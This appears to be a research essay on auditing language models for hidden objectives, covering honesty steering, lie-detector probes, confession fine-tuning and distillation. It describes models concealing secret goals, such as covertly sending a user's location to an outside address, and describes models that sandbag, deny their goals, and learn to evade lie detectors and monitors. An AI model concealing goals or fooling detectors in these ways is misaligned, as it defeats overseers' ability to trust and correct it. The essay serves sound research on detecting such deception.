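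The team also steered along the knowledge direction, which separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can answer. Steering toward "cannot answer" raised the rate at which the model denied knowing answers to hazardous questions from 5% to 70%, even though it still gave those answers when asked directly. Steering in random directions with the same strength raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. Steering the opposite way along the knowledge direction had no useful effect. In both experiments, the researchers found it easier to make the model conceal something than disclose more.

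These models had only ordinary training, and the hidden facts in the 27 scenarios came from the prompt. The test closest to an audit used the Gender Secret version of Llama. The researchers recomputed the knowledge direction in this model and steered along it. At every steering strength, the model revealed the user's gender more often than with a random direction of the same size.

This result is hard to interpret as disclosure. Steering toward knowing and steering toward not knowing both made the model reveal more, which would be odd if the direction made it more willing to report what it knew. Every revealing answer followed a turn that suggested the user was a man, so the model may have been repeating a clue from the conversation. The belief it had acquired in training did not change. Al Zami and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because they used one random direction and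 20 questions per condition, and the reader knew which answers were steered.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

Fine-tuning can also make a model admit what it is hiding. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and made two short conversations from each question. In one, the assistant answers correctly and confirms that its answer was true, and in the other, it answers wrongly and admits that its answer was false. None of the 770 conversations mentions a hidden objective.

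The team then gave the model long tasks, with a goal in the system prompt and strict instructions to keep that goal secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for conference visitors and chose only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

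This experiment includes the control that the AuditBench tests lack. The researchers also ran every task without a secret goal and asked the same questions. They combined the two sets of results in an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of admissions that are true and $R$ is the share of models with a secret goal that admit it. A model that always denies having a goal scores 0. A model that admits 97 of 100 real goals and makes 1 false admission in 100 control runs scores 0.98.

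The original GPT-4.1 scored 0, and the trained version averaged 0.98 across the four tasks. In the control runs, only 0% to 1% of the trained version's answers were false admissions. Evidently, training a model to admit mistakes does not have to make it admit to mistakes it didn't make, perhaps because half of the training conversations taught this model to stand by a true answer.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the model named the right goal. They divided each secret goal into three details and interviewed the model ten times after each task, counting a detail if the model gave it in at least five interviews. The trained model gave between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model gave none. Inserting an earlier admission into the original model's side of the conversation did not raise its score.

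The wording of the interview affected whether the model disclosed its objective. The interview began with a multiple-choice question, which committed the model to a short honest answer, and then moved to open questions. When the researchers left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly about the secret objective, the model denied or refused more often. They also gave the model an innocent cover story to tell if it revealed that it had a second goal. In three of the four tasks, it still disclosed as much about its real goal as it did without the cover story.

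These results are much clearer than any from honesty steering, but the task was easier because the secret goal was in the model's prompt. The model could disclose the goal by repeating that text, and the trained model reported its instructions whether or not it had succeeded in following them. A model that learned its objective in training has no such text to repeat, and it may be unable to describe the objective even when it answers honestly.

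The method also requires fine-tuning access rather than access to weights or activations. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The trained model completed its secret goals about as often as before, since the instructions were still in its prompt. Basani, Tan and Li found that a behaviour stored in the weights may not survive honesty training, so an auditor who fine-tunes a model organism to admit its objective needs to check that the model still has that objective.

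## What a null result would imply

A null result on both tests means that the model's projections on the sycophancy, malice and deception directions fall within the range of harmless fine-tunes, and that it still denies having hidden goals when steered toward honesty. The model may have no hidden objective, but the same result could occur if the objective is unrelated to character, the model does not know about it, the directions are wrong for this model, training has separated the directions from the behaviour, or the tests are too weak. An auditor can try to distinguish these explanations with further tests, because they imply different results.

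### No objective, or one that no trait carries

No test can prove that a model has no hidden objective, but that explanation of a null result gains support when methods that don't depend on traits or honesty also find nothing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) describes one such method, which compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues ran both versions of the model on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

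The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its differences translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". With this information, an agent built on GPT-5 did more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

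Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning could also show that an objective exists but that none of the measured traits reflects it. For example, if the activations have changed in a way that clearly relates to Russia, but the projections on every trait direction have not changed, the auditor was measuring the wrong traits. The auditor needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning to make this comparison.

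Changing one detail of a prompt is a simpler check than measuring persona vectors. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely a reflex than a plan to evade the monitor. If so, the model's activations might not shift along a deception direction. An auditor could still find the bias by changing only the applicant's nationality and comparing the two summaries.

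### An objective the model cannot report

Steering toward honesty can only bring out information a model has, and a model may have no information about why it behaves as it does. Hopkins and colleagues showed models example questions in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. The models sometimes chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the process that made the choice, the explanation is a sincere guess, and making the model more honest would not lead it to mention the star.

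A trained objective could work the same way. *Did you lie?* considers it likely that training could give a model misaligned goals without making it aware enough of them to report them.

An auditor can test whether a model lacks this knowledge or is hiding it by training a second model on the first model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the document-trained AuditBench models' answers to ordinary chat questions, then asked the copies about themselves. The copies seemed to pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the tendency to conceal it.

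When the original model's concealment training used SFT, the students disclosed the behaviour in 65% of answers under the most direct prompt, compared with 22% for the originals. When it used KTO, the students disclosed it in only 7% of answers, compared with 0.3% for the originals. The student figures are somewhat inflated because they average each student's best result from any point in training.

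The low figure for KTO may mean that the original models conceal so strongly that the students learned to conceal too, or that KTO made the originals lose knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving the students little to learn. Prasanna and colleagues favour the second explanation. A tool that describes activations in plain language named the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time in the SFT models, but only 5% to 6% in the KTO models. The KTO models also showed their behaviours in unnatural and sometimes incoherent ways during ordinary chat. Neither observation is decisive, since strong concealment might also make the behaviour harder for the tool to read.

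Some of the students' disclosures could have been made up, so the team repeated the procedure with an original model that had no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the student's answers matched the behaviour. For Emotional Bond and Self-Promotion, 16.5% did, mostly because Llama tends to make up a goal about engaging users or promoting its developer when pressed to name one. Students of the models that had these two behaviours disclosed them in 100% and 97% of answers.

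A model may also know its objective in some conversations but not in others. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that their probe rarely flagged the Bird Labs model's denials to free-tier users because the character who talks to those users "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

An auditor can put an example of the suspected behaviour into the conversation and ask again. If the model discloses its objective or shows the deception signal only after seeing the example, it probably did not have the relevant knowledge available before. This happened with the model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. However, the auditor must first guess the behaviour, and a model may recognise a behaviour in an example without having known about it beforehand.

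### A faulty direction or a weak test

Sheshadri and colleagues note that the same examples produce different activation differences in models with different weights, so a direction may not suit the model under investigation. Herbster and colleagues' direction carried over from ordinary Llama to the fine-tuned models, but an auditor can't assume the same for a new model.

The auditor can test the directions with a harmless secret. For example, the auditor could tell the suspect model in its prompt that a fictional company plans to close an office, instruct it to keep this confidential, and then ask about the plan. If activation along the deception direction rises when the model denies the plan, and steering toward honesty makes the model reveal it, then both directions work in this model at this layer, at least for secrets in a prompt. If they fail, the auditor can try other layers or recompute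 the directions.

This check is worth repeating while the model plays different roles, since trait directions can change with the character. Even then, a test may miss behaviour that appears only when a malicious persona is active. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider the limited understanding of personas the main obstacle to using probes for ambitious pre-release audits.

Training can also make a direction stop detecting a behaviour it used to detect. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), the research group FAR.AI studied the use of lie detectors during training and found that, depending on the conditions, models became more honest or learned to lie without setting off the detector. A null result from a detector that influenced a model's training is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a detector that did not. Auditors should ask the developer which detectors were used in training,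 and keep at least one that was not. If only the detector kept out of training responds to the model's denials, the other probably no longer detects them.

A null result sometimes means only that the test was too weak. In June 2026, *Did you lie?* reported that most of its detectors did poorly on trained lies, and by October Hollinsworth and colleagues had a probe that detected many of the same lies. Anyone who concluded that the models were telling the truth because the earlier detectors found no lies would have been wrong.

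Even a published sensitivity, the share of lies that a detector catches, can be wrong. The study that introduced the Apollo probe reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce that result for *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method described in the original study. After they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

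Asking too few questions also weakens a test. If a steered model discloses its objective in 2% of its answers, an auditor who collects 50 independent answers has a 36% chance of seeing no disclosure, because $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 answers. A lie detector can also miss a hidden objective because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false.

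The best way to check a test's strength is to run the whole test, with the same questions and thresholds, on model organisms made from the same base model. The share of planted objectives it finds estimates its sensitivity.

### How far silence lowers the probability

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective. Honesty steering leads 40 of these 100 to admit it and 90 of the other 900 to confess falsely. Of the 870 models that don't confess, 60 have a hidden objective. A null result therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 7%.

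In general, let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before the test, $s$ the share of models with an objective that make an admission, and $f$ the share of models without one that do. After silence, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The table keeps $p$ and $f$ at 10% and varies the sensitivity $s$.

| Sensitivity | Probability after silence | Probability after an admission |
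|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 87% | 1.6% | 49% |

With a sensitivity of 10%, models with and without a hidden objective are equally likely to produce a null result, so a null result provides no information. With a sensitivity of 87%, a null result is strong evidence against a hidden objective, cutting the probability of one to less than a sixth of its starting value.

The 87% is the midpoint of the 83% to 91% success rates in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. It is a generous figure because it counts the investigator's discoveries rather than the model's admissions. The investigator also did well on the models with KTO concealment, which Prasanna and colleagues believe have lost much of their knowledge of their own behaviour. If that is right, much of the success on those models probably came from something other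 than disclosure. The 10% rate of false confessions is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for this tool.

Better steering can't remove the risk from models that don't know their objective. Suppose that 60 of the 100 models with an objective know about it, and that 40 of those 60 admit it. That leaves 60 silent models with an objective, of which 20 conceal it and 40 are unaware of it. If steering became good enough to make every model disclose what it knows, the 40 unaware models would still be silent, and the probability that a silent model has an objective would be $40/850$, or 4.7%. An auditor would need a different kind of test to lower it further.

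Repeating the same test may not help much either. If every model with a hidden objective had a 40% chance of admitting it in each session, and every other model had a 10% chance of falsely confessing, ten sessions without an admission would reduce the probability that a model has an objective to about 0.2%. But if 40% of the models with an objective always admit it and the rest never do, the second session adds nothing to the first. Real models are probably somewhere in between, so an auditor learns more from a different method than from a tenth repetition.

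### From planted objectives to ones that arise in training

These calculations assume that a test is equally sensitive to objectives that arise in ordinary training and those that researchers plant. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Planted objectives may leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces in their models came from overfitting, because all the fine-tuning examples shared a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although some models also learned the intended behaviour less well. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so an objective that emerged from it might leave fainter traces, like those in the models trained on mixed data. A method that relies on these traces could then do well on model organisms but miss objectives that emerge from ordinary training.

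*Did you lie?* raises two further problems. A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector and lie more conspicuously than it would after release. And researchers who build model organisms have far less computing power and data than the developers of leading models, so their models' lies may be easier to detect than those that large-scale training could produce.

A null result could also understate how well the detector would work on a model that acquired its objective by accident. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental objective might never have had that training. Such a model might also hold its objective more coherently than a model organism does. Smith and colleagues think that fine-tuning often teaches a reflex instead of a belief, and a detector that fails on a reflex could still work on real deception.

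To settle this, researchers would need natural cases in which they are confident that a model is deceiving someone. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that no such set of examples existed. Some could come from several real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents tried to mislead people. But Smith and colleagues warn that deception outside the laboratory can be even harder to label, because the model's behavior has more possible explanations.

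Censored models offer a partial substitute, since their falsehoods come from their developers' training rather than a research team's. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on six models that often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. On all but the smallest model, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is encouraging, but the team kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful. The false and truthful answers also differed in content, whereas a model denying a hidden goal may use the same words as an honest model.

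An auditor can include these doubts in the calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test with 87% sensitivity on planted objectives is useless on the objective in question, so that a model with that objective would stay silent 90% of the time, as often as a model without one. The average chance of silence from a model with an objective is then

$$0.8 \times 0.13 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.284,$$

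and the probability after silence is 3.4% instead of 1.6%. If the chance that the test is useless is 50%, the probability is 6.0%, not much better than with the 40% test. Even a test that caught every planted objective would leave a probability of 2.2% if there were a 20% chance that it was useless on natural ones. Beyond a certain point, then, evidence that a test carries over to natural objectives is worth more than higher sensitivity on planted ones.

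### Whether misalignment shows in character

People who accept all of these numbers can still disagree about what a null result would imply, because they disagree about how closely goals and character are connected.

A null result would be reassuring if a misaligned goal usually comes with a misaligned character. On the persona-selection view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also predict that training a model to say "I don't know" when it does know will make the Assistant more willing to lie, whereas training it to say "I can't say" will not. If they are right, a model that has learned to deny its goal should be more deceitful in general, so flat projections on the trait directions would be good evidence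 against a hidden goal.

The opposing argument is that a model can have a worrying goal without having a bad character, as was largely true of the Qwen model that learned to seek power. On this view, a null result mainly rules out objectives that involve a bad character, and most worrying objectives may not involve one.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. A thorough test of the Assistant's traits would then cover all the model's goals. At the other extreme, the language model has alien goals and uses the Assistant only as a mask, so the Assistant's traits reveal little about those goals.

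An experiment by Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggests that preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The pre-trained model behind it showed no such preference in similar tests. The three researchers do not think this settles the matter, because the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the user's lines.

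Their intermediate possibility is the most awkward for trait directions. Training might teach a model to switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to choose whichever character each user finds most engaging, even if no character cares about engagement.

Deception could work like this too. Suppose a language model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be generally knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer.

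Both tests could give a null result in this case. Bob isn't lying, so a direction that detects a character's deceit would find none, and steering him toward honesty wouldn't give him knowledge of the Olympics. The auditor could ask about the Olympics and another event from 2024 in the same question. If Alice were lying about the Olympics, she could still describe the other event, but Bob would know about neither. The auditor could also check whether the activations that distinguish characters change suddenly when the forbidden subject comes up.

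Whether the switch to Bob counts as lying depends on what holds the belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that if language models have mental states, the strongest candidates for having them are the model as it runs in a single conversation and two kinds of entity defined by a persona. Bob is honest if beliefs belong to personas, but if they belong to the running model, it can use the knowledge as Alice and deny it as Bob, which looks more like concealment. For an audit, whether the knowledge can still be recovered matters more than who holds it.

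The source of a possible objective can help an auditor decide how much weight to give each position. A null result is more reassuring when the main worry is training data that a malicious or careless person might have written, since such data tends to change the model's character, than when it is a long course of reinforcement learning that rewarded results. Marks, Lindsey and Olah note that networks have learned to pursue goals in chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any pre-training, and they expect larger-scale training to create more opportunities for goals outside any persona. However, they did not find that the persona-selection view became less useful for predicting behaviour in 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training.

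### Weak and strong hopes for lie detectors

*Did you lie?* distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful auditing tool among many. A moderate signal is enough for this, even if the detector responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a particular goal.

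Auditors might concentrate on the weak hope because they ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model may also be unaware of its harmful goals, so auditors need to look for those goals directly. They might instead concentrate on the strong hope because the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals in many situations to pursue them consistently without getting caught. Evidence about beliefs could then be more informative than a single bad action, which might be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat.

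A null result matters most to the strong hope, because the claim that a model has no hidden goal treats a detector's failure to find one as evidence. Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument such a claim would need, which combines the share of lies a detector misses in tests with assumptions about how well the tests match real use. They conclude that current methods are far from supporting the strong hope, while the weak hope remains plausible. Even with heavy optimisation, their best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, a large open model, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, and that figure is for prompted lies.

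Hollinsworth and colleagues' later probe is better, but it catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest denials, so it still supports the weak hope much more than the strong one. If an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a particular goal and tests one denial, a flag raises that probability to about 69%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 6.4%.
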